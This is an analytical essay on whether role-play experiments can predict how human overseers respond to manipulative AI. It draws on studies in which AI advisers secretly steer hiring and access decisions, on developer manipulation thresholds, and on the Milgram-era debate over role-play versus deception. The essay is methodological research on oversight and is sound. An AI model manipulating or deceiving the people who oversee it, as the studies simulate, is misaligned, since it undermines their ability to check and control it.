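# Can role-play experiments tell us how humans would respond to a manipulative AI?

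## Role-play experiments and the argument built on them

Role-play experiments on AI manipulation ask a person to play someone who must make or approve a decision while an AI, or another person acting as one, tries to steer it. In one, a paid participant sits on an imaginary hiring committee, reads a job description and two candidates' profiles, and discusses the choice with an AI consultant. Sometimes the consultant has secret instructions to make the participant choose the weaker candidate. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, ran this scenario and three others with 120 people and found that decisions matched the AI's hidden goal 65.4% of the time when participants had no warning system.

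Results like this one matter because companies and governments expect people to oversee AI systems as these grow more capable. An overseer has the authority and the task to approve, check or stop what an AI does. If an AI can talk overseers out of doing that job, human oversight protects less than it seems to. No one can run the decisive test, in which a dangerous system manipulates a real overseer and real damage follows. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) rule it out on ethical grounds, because experimenters cannot defend inflicting real harm on their participants. Researchers therefore use role-play instead. The best-known early attempt is the AI-box experiment, a set of role-plays from the 2000s in which one person played a confined AI and tried to talk another into letting it out.

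The methods differ in what participants believe. In a role-play experiment, they know that the situation is invented and act as if it were real. In a deception experiment, the researchers lead them to believe something false about the situation so that they act in earnest. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, told some participants that they were trying out a new investment platform, but the platform did not exist. A field test reaches people during their ordinary work, and they do not know that a particular message or request is a test, as when a company sends its own staff a fake phishing email.

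Studies often mix these methods. Wachowiak's participants knew that they were not really hiring anyone, but they did not know which of their AI advisers had a hidden aim. The researchers made two of each participant's four advisers honest so that people would not assume manipulation, and explained the design afterwards. The study therefore combined role-play about the hiring with deception about the advisers. A participant could sincerely try to find the better candidate and still be misled. However, the role-play left out the consequences of a bad hire, since no firm would suffer and no one would have to answer for it.

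Most of these studies measure only whether people do what the manipulator wants, whatever their reason. Wachowiak and colleagues counted a success for the AI whenever the final decision matched its hidden goal. A volunteer who preferred the weaker candidate from the start therefore counted the same as one whom the AI persuaded.

### Manipulation, persuasion, deception and coercion

People can give way for any reason, so knowing that they did tells us little about the kind of influence at work. Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion very broadly, as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does, and then separate its forms by how they operate. Rational persuasion is open about its goals, offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's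 capacity to reason, by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. Deception is a form of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Coercion differs from manipulation in that it forcibly narrows a person's choices and can leave their reasoning intact.

In the hiring case, a consultant that openly argues for a candidate based on her record is persuading. If it invents a gap in her rival's employment history, it is manipulating the volunteer by deceiving him. It would be coercing him if it locked his account until he agreed. It is harder to classify a consultant that hides its aim but makes only true and relevant points, all favoring one candidate. The hidden aim means this doesn't meet the definition of rational persuasion, but the volunteer may still weigh everything he is told competently. Whether this is manipulation depends on whether one-sided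 truth counts as misrepresentation, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

Akbulut and colleagues also separate two harms of manipulation. The process is always harmful because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation, while the outcome is harmful only if the manipulation works and the change goes against the person's interests. They call their measure of changed beliefs and actions "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative", because people may change their minds in response to good arguments as well as bad ones. The same caution applies to overseers. An overseer who approves an AI's request because the AI gave her an excellent reason has done her job properly, but she would still count as having given way in these studies.

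### What a result can support

How good a piece of evidence is depends on the claim it is used to support. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) make this point about tests of AI models in *Validating Claims About AI*. Their example is a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but gives little support to the claim that it can reason in general. Evidence from experiments on people must also fit the claim, and psychologists usually check this by assessing several kinds of validity.

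An experiment has internal validity if it can show that what the experimenter changed caused the result. Suppose overseers are randomly assigned either to talk to an AI or to read a neutral briefing, and those who talk to the AI approve a risky request more often. The conversation probably caused the difference. Without the briefing group, the experimenter couldn't rule out that the overseers would have approved the request anyway.

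A study has construct validity if it measures the abstract concept it is meant to measure. A study of resistance to manipulation may instead measure something else, such as politeness or ignorance. For example, an overseer who knows nothing about file permissions may grant an AI too much access, whether or not the AI manipulates him, because he cannot tell a normal request from an excessive one.

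External validity is how far a finding holds for people, settings and times other than those studied. A volunteer who exchanges ten messages with an unfamiliar chatbot may respond differently from a trained operator who has worked with the same system for a year and can ask a colleague for advice.

How much validity a study needs also depends on whether it is used to show that something can happen or to estimate how often it happens. One sound demonstration is enough to show that something can happen, as when Akbulut and colleagues report that the model they tested can change people's beliefs and behaviour in experimental settings. The 65.4% figure is a rate, so it generalises beyond the experiment only if the participants, tasks and manipulators represent the cases of interest.

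The choice of task alone can greatly change the AI's success rate. When Wachowiak and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models instead of human participants and 14 scenarios instead of four, the AI's success rate without a warning system ranged from under 10% to over 90%, depending on the scenario and the models. An average across such different results reflects the scenarios the researchers happened to choose. It would be a mistake to read 65.4% as the chance that an AI adviser will succeed in influencing a hiring manager, let alone the overseer of a powerful system.

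### The argument in four premises

People who cite these experiments as evidence about real oversight rarely write the inference out. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Participants playing overseers gave way.
2. They did so because of what the manipulator said, and not because of the experiment's rules or a wish to please the experimenter.
3. People who believed the situation real would have acted the same.
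4. Real overseers, their organisations and the AIs they face resemble the experiment where it matters.

So real overseers would give way.

The first premise includes a judgement about who counts as an overseer, as well as a report of what happened. Of the four scenarios given to Wachowiak's participants, the closest to oversight is one in which a coding agent asks for permission to read and write the user's whole home directory. The member of a hiring committee is taking advice, which is a different job from supervising the adviser. Evidence about how people respond to advice can still bear on oversight, but only when combined with the fourth premise.

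The second premise is mostly a matter of internal validity. The rules of an experiment can themselves lead participants to give way. In Wachowiak's hiring scenario, the conversation runs for a fixed number of turns and the participant must then choose, whereas a real manager could postpone the decision, call a former employer or end the conversation. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to see and do it. In either case, the study would record people giving way, but a less skilled manipulator would have produced much the same result.

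The third premise needs little argument in a successful deception experiment, because participants already believe the situation is real. In a role-play it has to be argued for, and it can fail in either direction. Someone with a real firm to protect may check more carefully than a volunteer does. But real stakes can also involve fear, fatigue and loyalty, which a manipulator may be able to exploit. Doubts about role-playing therefore don't justify assuming that the experiment exaggerates the danger.

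The fourth premise is the broadest and covers most of what people mean by external validity. It requires resemblance only in the relevant respects, which is reasonable, but someone has to specify them. Plausible candidates are training, the right to consult others, the length of the relationship, and the AI's ability, which changes with every new model.

The argument depends on all four premises, so moderate doubts about them add up. Suppose a reader accepts the first premise outright and gives each of the other three an 80% probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The probability that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The remaining 49% is the probability that the experiment fails to support the conclusion through this argument. It is not the probability that real overseers are safe, because the conclusion may be true on other grounds, such as the long record of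 successful fraud.

It takes weaker premises to show that some real overseers would give way than to show that most would. For the weaker conclusion, we need only assume that a few participants gave way for the right reason, that at least some of them would also have done so in a real situation, and that some real workplace is similar enough to the experiment. For the stronger one, the proportion who give way must also carry over from the experiment to real workplaces. Much of the disagreement over these experiments arises because one side defends the claim that some overseers would give way, while the other attacks the claim about how many would.

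The reassuring inference, that real overseers would resist manipulation because participants did, needs matching premises, which people tend to examine less closely. Participants must have resisted because they saw through the manipulator or reasoned well, not because the rules let them refuse without penalty or because they had guessed that the study was about manipulation and wanted to look alert. People must be at least as steadfast in real situations as in role-play. Real overseers must be no more tired, hurried or dependent on the AI than the participants were, and the manipulator in the experiment must have been as capable, and have tried as hard, as the one the overseers will face.

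In one respect, it is harder to show that people would resist a manipulative AI than to show that they might give way. Where a single failure can do great damage, the rate of giving way must be very low, and small studies cannot show that it is. If none of 60 participants gives way, the true rate among people like them could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. An overseer with that rate would give way about fifty times in a thousand attempts. This uncertainty comes from sampling alone, and any doubts about role-playing would add to it.

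### Who relies on such evidence

Developers already draw the reassuring kind of inference. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The threshold for harmful manipulation, which the company labels exploratory, is the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", where severe harm could reasonably result. The word "systematically" makes this closer to a rate claim than to an existence claim. If a model reaches none of the framework's thresholds, the company deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment. A model that reaches the manipulation threshold needs safeguards and a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable,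 before the company can release it to outside users.

Google DeepMind drew this inference in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), under an earlier version of the framework. Its evidence on whether the model could change minds came from a study of 610 people recruited online. On most measures the model moved their beliefs and behaviour more than a set of flashcards did, but not significantly more than its predecessor, and the results did not come near the company's early-warning level. The company concluded that the model had not reached the manipulation threshold. It found the same for its other thresholds, so it judged the model acceptable for deployment.

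This use of the study is defensible if the matching premises hold. Akbulut and colleagues, who describe the methods behind this result in more detail, concede that an online study is necessarily removed from real-world settings and exposes no one to real harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, again has a chapter assessing harmful manipulation against the company's threshold.

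European law gives developers another reason to collect such evidence. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues summarise it, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An experiment that changes opinions about fictional investment funds cannot directly show significant harm, so a regulator who used it would have to infer the harm from the change in opinions.

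A code of practice for general-purpose models accompanies the Act. The experts who led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter describe it, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, as a voluntary way for providers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter requires providers to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that signatories must write scenarios of how each risk could arise in real-world settings. For manipulation, that means stating which features of an experiment carry over to those settings.

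Neither the code nor the company framework focuses on manipulation of an AI's overseer. The code lists manipulation and loss of control as separate risks. Google DeepMind classes harmful manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses a model against other people. It puts models that might undermine human control in a separate category, with a threshold for stealth (getting around basic oversight) and for awareness of their own situation. An AI that manipulates the person supervising it belongs in both categories. Studies of the public's views on policy or investment are more direct evidence about misuse, and applying them to overseers relies heavily on the fourth premise.

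## Whether role-playing can replace deception in experiments

Social psychologists have long disagreed about whether people in a role-play act as they would if they believed the situation was real. In the 1960s they usually deceived participants. Some who objected to this proposed role-playing as a substitute, and others answered that it would produce opinions instead of data. The dispute ran into the 1980s. Researchers ran several experiments with both deceived and informed participants, and these comparisons bear on the third premise of the argument about overseers, that people who believed the situation was real would have acted the same.

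### Kelman's case against deception

Experimenters at the time might present a study of social influence as a study of perception, or ask participants to give electric shocks that never reached anyone. Geller (1975), in *A Role-Playing Simulation of Obedience*, collects objections from Herbert Kelman and other critics. They thought that deception showed too little respect for participants, that psychologists had come to treat it as a game, and that the results did not always justify it. They also thought it could harm research, because people who learn that psychologists lie become suspicious, and researchers may eventually run out of participants naive enough to deceive.

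In *Human use of human subjects*, Kelman (1967) wanted better methods than deception but did not call for a ban. He wrote that many significant problems "probably cannot be investigated without the use of deception", at least with the methods of the day (quoted in the review *Deception in Experiments*). He considered role-playing the most promising alternative. Researchers in international relations already used simulations, and he had made some preliminary attempts himself. The experimenter would tell participants what was invented and ask them to treat it as real, so the study would rely on their willingness to cooperate.

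*The Rights of the Subject in Social Research* (Kelman, 1972) traced the ethical problem to the investigator's power over participants. Participants feel that they have neither the knowledge nor the right to question a procedure, because the investigator designed the situation, knows its purpose and has the prestige of science behind him. Patients can object that a treatment isn't in their interest, but participants can't object to a study on that ground because it isn't meant to benefit them.

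Even when participants are told everything about the experiment, the experimenter is still in charge. This is a problem for experiments on oversight, because a volunteer who plays an overseer has authority in the story but is following the experimenter's instructions in the laboratory, and may carry that deference into the role.

### Freedman's objection

Jonathan Freedman replied in 1969 with an article subtitled "Psychology by consensus". In most circumstances, he wrote, role-playing took psychology back to a time "when intuition and consensus took the place of data". Someone who says what he would do in a situation has given an opinion about behaviour, and psychologists run experiments because such opinions are often wrong. His argument, as Geller reports it, can be put in three premises:

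1. Role-playing participants say what people would do, without doing it.
2. What people say about this is often wrong, above all when the true result is surprising.
3. No established theory tells researchers in advance when role-playing will give the right answer, so they would have to run the deception experiment anyway to find out.

So role-playing cannot replace deception.

Whether role-players merely say what people would do depends on the kind of role-playing. In passive role-playing, a participant reads or hears a description of a situation and predicts what would happen. In active role-playing, he acts the situation out, usually with other people playing their parts, and the researcher records what he does. Freedman described a continuum from explaining a scenario to a class and asking for guesses to taking someone through the entire experiment with all its props, but he knew of no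 study at the active end. His objection applies fully to passive role-playing. An active role-player does behave, but his behaviour has a different meaning than it would in a real situation because he knows, for example, that he isn't hurting anyone when he presses the switch.

The hiring experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues was active in this sense. The researchers did not ask participants to guess how a hiring committee would respond, so Freedman's complaint about guesswork does not apply.

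It also matters whom the participant plays. He can respond as himself in an imagined situation or portray someone else, such as a prison guard or a security officer. Portraying someone else brings guesswork back into active role-playing, because the participant has to decide what such a person is like. Movahedi (1977), in *Role Playing*, argued that people then act out the popular image of the role. A real police officer's conduct comes from continual dealings with fellow officers, supervisors, prosecutors and hostile members of the public, and a volunteer playing an officer does not have those relationships. A volunteer asked to play the overseer of an AI would likewise have no manager, colleagues or backlog of other requests.

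### How well people predict behaviour

*Effectiveness of a Typical-Person Heuristic for the Prediction of Conformity Behavior* (Sakai, 2012) provides direct evidence on Freedman's claim that people predict behaviour badly. It used a film of an experiment on group pressure that followed Solomon Asch's design, in which the experimenter's accomplices all give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the one real participant answers. The real participants, students at a Japanese university, had gone along with the group on 38.2% of the critical trials.

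Sakai showed the film, shot from the real participant's seat, to new students from the same university and explained the trick to most of them. He asked 48 of them to answer as they would have in the experiment, and they conformed on only 12.7% of the trials. Another 48 wrote down what a typical student of their own sex would have answered, and those answers conformed on 38.2% of the trials, the same rate as in the real experiment. Sakai suggests that the students who answered for themselves may not have wanted to look like conformists.

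So Freedman was right, at least here, about people's predictions of their own behaviour. But people who know a situation well can sometimes predict the average behaviour of others, though they are worse at predicting how much people differ. The real participants' scores had a standard deviation of 4.15 errors out of 12, against 2.79 for the predictions about typical students. This suggests that more participants than predicted either held out almost completely or gave in almost every time. These extremes matter more than the average where one overseer's failure could do great damage. A survey that asks professionals whether an AI could talk them into something relies on self-prediction, which did worse in Sakai's comparison.

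Freedman's point about the lack of a theory has held up better than his point about guesswork. Movahedi thought both sides of the debate were confused, but he agreed that social psychology lacked the kind of established theory that physicists can use to determine whether two techniques measure the same thing. Geller answered that it was unscientific to dismiss a method because the theory behind it was a long way off. He also thought psychologists needed a theory relating role-playing to real life, not to deception. Geller's argument is a good reason to keep studying role-playing, but it doesn't help someone who wants to rely on a particular role-play result now. They can only look at how role-players have compared with deceived participants in similar experiments.

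### The early comparisons

Greenberg made the first important comparison in 1967, when he used role-play to try to reproduce Stanley Schachter's finding that anxious people, especially firstborn and only children, want company. Students sat at classroom desks, looked at a shock generator at the front of the room and pretended they were about to take part in an experiment. Geller reports that trying to make some students more anxious than others did not have the predicted effect. The predicted results appeared only when Greenberg regrouped the students by how anxious they said they had been. Regrouping gives up the advantage of random assignment, since people who readily feel anxious may want company for other reasons.

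Willis and Willis (1970) compared deceived participants with role-players in a study of conformity. In both groups, people conformed more to a partner who seemed more competent at the task. The experimenters expected that, among deceived participants, the partner's competence would matter more when the instructions presented the partner's answers as information than when they stressed social influence. The role-players did not show this subtler effect.

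Horowitz and Rothschild (1970) varied how much the role-players knew. "Prebriefed" participants knew about the experimenter's accomplices and that their own behaviour was under study. "Forewarned" participants knew only that the experimenter would mislead them in some way. Only the forewarned group behaved like deceived participants, and that group was still partly deceived. Hamilton (1974), whose analysis Geller draws on throughout, concluded that results from prebriefed role-playing hold only for people who know in advance how the deception would have worked.

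Her objection is especially serious for studies of manipulation. Participants who know exactly how an adviser plans to mislead them can hardly be misled in that way, so fully informing them removes what the experiment is meant to test. This is presumably why Wachowiak and colleagues did not disclose the advisers' hidden aims.

Holmes and Bennett (1974) found a different limit: role-players could report anxiety as deceived participants did, but they did not show the physiological changes that go with it. People know what a frightened person says and can say it without being afraid. A calm volunteer playing an overseer would therefore tell us little about a manipulator that succeeds by frightening or exhausting the overseer.

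The study by Willis and Willis suggests that role-playing may reproduce obvious main effects but miss interactions, which would explain much of this. A main effect is the difference one factor makes by itself, such as the partner's competence. In an interaction, the difference one factor makes depends on another. Most people would guess that we follow competent partners, but few would guess how this depends on the wording of the instructions. Role-players who relied on common sense would therefore reproduce the main effect and miss the interaction, and role-playing would confirm only what people already expected.

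The evidence for this pattern is thin. Greenberg's role-players did not respond as predicted even to a simple change in anxiety. Wahl (1972) repeated Willis and Willis's conformity study and found, unlike them, that both forewarned and prebriefed role-players responded to the instructions about information as deceived participants did. With one clear case for the pattern and one against, it is better to treat it as a reason to test role-playing on surprising results than as an established fact.

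Arthur Miller reviewed the early studies in 1972 and judged that "the prospects for role playing as an alternative to deception are very poor". He also warned that even when a replication succeeds, the same results need not have the same causes. Geller objects that many of the failures came from weak versions of the method. Greenberg's students worked mostly on paper, and in Darroch and Steiner's (1970) study of attitude change, the role-players only imagined what they would do. A fair test needed active role-playing and a result that people could not have guessed.

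### Milgram's obedience study

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s produced such a result. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) describes the best-known version. A volunteer came to help with what he thought was a study of punishment and learning. A rigged draw made him the "teacher" and an actor the "learner". He watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair in the next room, then sat down at a machine with 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts. Each time the learner made a mistake in a memory test, the teacher had to give the learner a shock 15 volts stronger than the last.

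No shocks reached the learner, but the teacher heard recorded protests. The learner complained about his heart at 150 volts, refused to answer at 300 and later fell silent. When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used a fixed series of prods, ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". Milgram counted a teacher as obedient if he continued to the 450-volt switch.

In this version, 26 of the 40 participants (65%) did so. According to Simply Psychology's *Milgram Experiment*, Yale psychology students had predicted 1.2%. Geller notes that a group of psychiatrists also failed to foresee the result. This is the best example for Freedman's side, because anyone relying on passive role-playing would have concluded that almost no one would obey.

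Don Mixon (1972) repeated Milgram's study as active role-playing. He told participants that nothing was real, showed them a paper diagram of the shock machine, and read both the experimenter's and the learner's lines himself. Six of ten men playing opposite a male experimenter went to 450 volts, as did all ten women playing opposite a female experimenter and four of ten graduate students who already knew Milgram's work. Some participants trembled, gasped or laughed nervously. O'Leary, Tomich and Willis (1970) gave students extracts from Milgram's description of his method, so they knew the victim would feel nothing, and 70% obeyed fully.

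These figures look close to Milgram's, but Mixon's groups were very small. A result of six out of ten has a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88%. Geller also doubts that a paper machine and one man reading two parts could produce anything like the original pressure. He suspects that something in the setup helped Mixon's participants predict the result instead of living through it.

### Mixon's explanation of the failed forecasts

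Mixon thought the forecasts failed because the forecasters imagined a different situation from the one Milgram's participants faced. In the laboratory, the learner's screams suggested that he was being injured, but the experimenter's calm suggested that everything was under control. A short written description tends to make it clear that the shocks are dangerous, so readers expect people to refuse. On this view, obedience depended on how clearly the scene signalled real harm.

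To test the idea, Mixon went back to passive role-playing. He read people part of a description of the experiment, asked them to say how it would continue, and varied the information he gave them. Predicted obedience ranged from zero to 90%, depending on the description.

Martin Orne and Charles Holland made a related argument in 1968. As Russell summarises it, participants could assume that neither the experimenter nor Yale would let anyone come to serious harm, whatever they heard through the wall. One participant who had obeyed explained afterwards that the researchers would not make trouble for themselves by injuring someone.

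Mixon's experiment shows that predictions depend heavily on the description. It is weaker evidence about why Milgram's participants obeyed, as Geller points out, because predicting how a story ends may involve quite a different process from operating the shock machine. A researcher who already knows the true rate can also adjust a description until the predictions match it. Nobody knows the true rate for overseers of future AI systems, so researchers have no figure to match, and a spread of predictions from zero to 90% leaves the question open.

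The finding still matters in practice for anyone writing a role-play about AI, because participants who read that an AI is dangerous are in a different situation from those who read that engineers have tested it, even if the AI says the same things to both. A real overseer may well get both messages at once.

### Geller's replication

Geller set out to do active role-playing properly. Milgram chaired his dissertation committee and lent him the original equipment. Geller recruited men through New York newspapers and ran 91 of them through three versions of the study. A "project director" told them that the shocks were fake and that the others were acting, and asked them to respond as themselves. The director never played a part, so participants always had someone they could believe. During the sessions, about 81% still believed that the shocks were not real, and most of the others were unsure.

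Using three versions of the experiment made the test more demanding. Milgram had found that obedience fell sharply when the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. The drop was smaller, and not statistically significant, when the learner had agreed to take part only if he could stop when he wished. Geller reasoned that role-playing should reproduce these differences as well as the headline figure. He also had two judges rate from videotape how involved each man was in the role, and compared the most and least involved thirds. The table shows how many men went to 450 volts.

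| Version | Milgram's deceived participants | All role-players | Most involved third | Least involved third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room | 26 of 40 (65%) | 16 of 31 (52%) | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Orders by telephone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Learner may stop when he wishes | 16 of 40 (40%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The role-players as a whole did not differ significantly from Milgram's participants in any of the three versions. Geller was most encouraged by the most involved men, whose obedience rates in the second and third versions almost exactly matched Milgram's. His explanation was that role-players can obey for two reasons. An involved participant gives in to the experimenter's pressure, as a deceived one would, while a detached participant continues because he knows the shocks are fake and has no reason to stop. Detached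 participants should therefore keep obeying even when the experimenter leaves the room, and more than half of the least involved third did.

This explanation is plausible, but the samples are too small to establish it. A result may be quite different from Milgram's even if the difference is not statistically significant. With the experimenter in the room, the data are compatible with role-players obeying anywhere from about 36 percentage points less often than deceived participants to about 10 points more often. The study used several versions to test for changes such as the fall from 52% to 33% when the orders came by telephone, but that fall could easily be chance. Even among the most involved men, the corresponding fall was not significant.

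The way involvement was measured is also a problem. The judges looked for signs of emotion and rated the men who later refused as more involved from the first three minutes. Geller takes this as evidence that knowing the outcome did not bias the ratings. But a man who is visibly upset early on may already be more likely to refuse. If so, a group chosen for involvement will contain more refusers whether or not its members experienced the scene as real. The results for the middle third also fit the theory badly. With the experimenter in the room, only three of its ten members obeyed, fewer than in either of the other groups, and Geller says that this third's responses are hard to explain.

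He also asked the men whether they would have acted the same way if they had believed in the shocks. He had complete data for 40 of the 41 men who had obeyed fully, and 19 of these 40 answered "not at all the same". Of the 19 least involved men, 12 gave this answer. People are poor judges of what they would do, as the forecasts of Milgram's results and Sakai's students both show, so these answers cannot establish how the men would have acted. They do show that a count of people who gave way in a role-play can include many who thought they would have acted differently if they had believed it was real.

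### The problem of the yardstick

All these comparisons treat the deception experiment as the standard that role-playing has to meet, which makes sense only if participants believed the deception. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) reanalyses an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, of how far participants believed the shocks were real. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, those who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who did not. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that the analysis covered 656 questionnaires and that 56% of participants refused at some point. Gina Perry told Dolan that believers were two and a half times as likely to refuse as non-believers.

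Russell reports that Milgram answered the sceptics by pointing out that 80.1% of participants said afterwards that the shocks were "fully" or "probably" real. Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris reanalysed Milgram's data and write in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief that the shocks were real. They also count 20 replications around the world, and ask why people would have been so upset if they had known that the shocks were false.

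The role-playing studies weaken that last argument, because they show that people can be absorbed enough in a scene to become visibly distressed without believing it is real. Mixon's actors trembled. Geller filmed men grimacing, pleading and stammering over shocks that most of them knew were fake, and one man cried after the session.

Part of the disagreement about belief may come from how each side counts believers. Milgram's 80.1% includes both people who were certain the shocks were real and people who thought they probably were, while Perry and colleagues compare those who fully believed with everyone else. Both sides also rely on what participants said afterwards. A man who had gone to 450 volts had good reason to say, and perhaps to persuade himself, that he had never believed the shocks were real. We therefore cannot tell from the questionnaires whether people obeyed because they had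 doubts or claimed to have had doubts because they had obeyed.

If doubt did lead people to obey, some of Milgram's participants, like Geller's detached role-players, continued because they thought no one was being hurt. This could partly explain why the role-plays and the original experiment had similar results, and the obedience rate among participants who believed the shocks were real would be lower than 65%. A similar bias could affect role-plays about AI, since volunteers know that approving a risky request will cause no real damage.

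The choice of 65% as the standard is also somewhat arbitrary. Social Science Space (2014) reports that full obedience across Milgram's 23 versions ranged from zero to 92.5% and averaged 43%. In a version that Milgram left out of his book, participants brought a friend or relative to be the learner, and Russell reports that 15% obeyed fully. A role-play result of 50% or 60% could count as a success or a failure depending on which version it is compared with.

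Movahedi raised a more basic doubt about what either method had measured. Milgram saw people press levers, Mixon saw people act as if they were pressing them, and both called this obedience. It could also have been cooperation with a researcher or, in Mixon's case, willingness to play the part of an actor. Matching percentages cannot show which it was. Recent work on Milgram's recordings makes this doubt more concrete. PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026) describes a study in which Kaposi and Sumeghy listened to 136 complete sessions to check whether the participants classed as obedient had followed the rules of the memory test.

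Critics of judging role-playing by its agreement with deception experiments proposed different tests. For Hamilton, a simulation succeeds if it reproduces the process behind the behaviour as well as the outcome, which requires a theory of that process. Greenwood (1983), in *Role-playing as an experimental strategy in social psychology*, objected that researchers had uncritically tested role-playing against deception experiments of questionable validity, and that most of the role-plays they tested lacked realism and involvement. He proposed judging both methods by whether they achieve "experimental realism", meaning that participants take the situation seriously and it affects them.

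Movahedi had already argued that realism in this sense is not enough. People sweat, shout and cry in psychodrama, a form of therapy in which patients act out scenes, but their reactions prove nothing about a theory unless the conditions that the theory specifies are present. His objection seems right for oversight. A volunteer may become thoroughly absorbed in an argument with an AI, but if the claim is about people who are responsible for a real system and have colleagues to consult, his absorption cannot make up for lacking both. Realism still helps, because we learn even less from a bored volunteer who clicks "approve" to finish the session.

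Geller cites a suggestion from 1974 that researchers should compare both deception experiments and role-plays with behaviour outside the laboratory, instead of ranking one method above the other, because both try to simulate that behaviour. No one could make this comparison for Milgram's question, since it would have meant watching people being ordered to injure strangers. It is more feasible for some decisions that overseers make, such as whether to approve a request for access, because organisations keep records of them.

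## How behaviour in a role compares with behaviour in earnest

Computer security researchers can watch people make the same decision in a role and in earnest without hurting anyone. Their field is also the closest match to overseeing an AI, because a user who sees a warning has to decide whether to stop or carry on. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) reported what they called the first test of whether role-players protect a password as carefully as people who are themselves at risk.

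### Passwords and phishing emails

The researchers recruited 67 customers of one bank, most of them students, around the Harvard campus and gave them tasks to do on the bank's website. Nineteen played a doctor and logged in to a test account. Another 20 played the same doctor but also read that the doctor wanted to protect the password. The other 28 used their own accounts, so as far as they knew, their own passwords were at risk.

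The researchers then made the site look less safe at each login. They first removed the browser's signs of an encrypted connection, then the personal picture that customers use to recognise the bank's real site. Finally, they put a full-page warning in front of the login form, advising people to leave. The table shows how many entered their password anyway, excluding people whose actions the researchers could not confirm.

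| Group | No signs of encryption | Picture missing | Full-page warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a doctor | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Playing a security-conscious doctor | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Using their own account | 27 of 27 | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

Some 63% of all the role-players continued past the full-page warning, compared with 36% of the people using their own accounts. Schechter and colleagues concluded that role-playing makes people less vigilant. A possible reason comes from an earlier study they cite, in which Whalen and Inkpen asked people to shop online with invented credit card details. Many did not check whether a page was secure because the data was not theirs.

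The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The difference is statistically significant when both groups of role-players are combined, but not when the ordinary role-players alone are compared with the own-account group. The data are compatible with ordinary role-players ignoring the warning anywhere from about 11 percentage points less often than the own-account group to about 50 points more often. The researchers also left out three people from the own-account group who said they had entered their passwords, because the software had no record of it. If all three were right, 11 of the 25 people in that group would have carried on despite the warning, and even the combined difference would no longer be significant. On the other hand, a few role-players forgot their instructions and logged in to their own accounts. The researchers still counted them as role-players, which may have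 made the gap look smaller than it was.

The first two columns matter more for oversight than the last. Real stakes made almost no difference until the warning was unmistakable. Stakes only help people who have noticed the danger, and an AI may manipulate its overseer without the overseer noticing anything wrong. In that case, a role-play without stakes could be closer to reality than the last column suggests.

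The own-account group was only partly acting in earnest, since its members knew they were in a study. Andrew Patrick argued in *Commentary on new usable security research* that the researchers had misunderstood the psychology of taking part in research, and that their results overstate how often people ignore such warnings in real life. Schechter and colleagues accept that participants may have felt safe in a university building and obliged to finish because they were paid $25. They add that people who know they are being watched may also be more careful than usual.

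A second experiment isolated the effect of knowing what a study is about. In *Phishing for the Truth*, Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2013) asked 117 people to play a role and deal with 50 emails, some of them phishing attempts, but told only half that the study was about phishing. The informed half handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer over their decisions. They were better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones, not just more suspicious of every email.

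Both halves were role-playing, so the experiment does not compare role-play with real behaviour. It does show that people who know the purpose of a role-play can look more resistant than they are. Researchers sometimes have to tell participants the purpose. In *Phishing risks in a university student community* (2020), the ethics approval required students' formal consent before the researchers could send them a scam email, so every student was on guard.

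This warning worked where the one in Schechter's study did not. Schechter's second group learned that their character cared about security, whereas Parsons's informed group learned what the researchers were measuring. A role-play about AI manipulation can therefore make volunteers less careful than they would be in real life, since they have nothing to lose if they approve a bad request, but also more suspicious, since they may be watching for a trick. The size of each effect will vary between studies, so researchers cannot assume that the two cancel out.

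### Imagined resistance and real compliance

People who only imagine a situation tend to overestimate how much they would resist. In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) asked 197 young women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked them three sexually harassing questions, such as whether people found them desirable. Sixty-eight percent said they would refuse to answer at least one question, and more than a quarter expected to walk out or confront the interviewer rudely.

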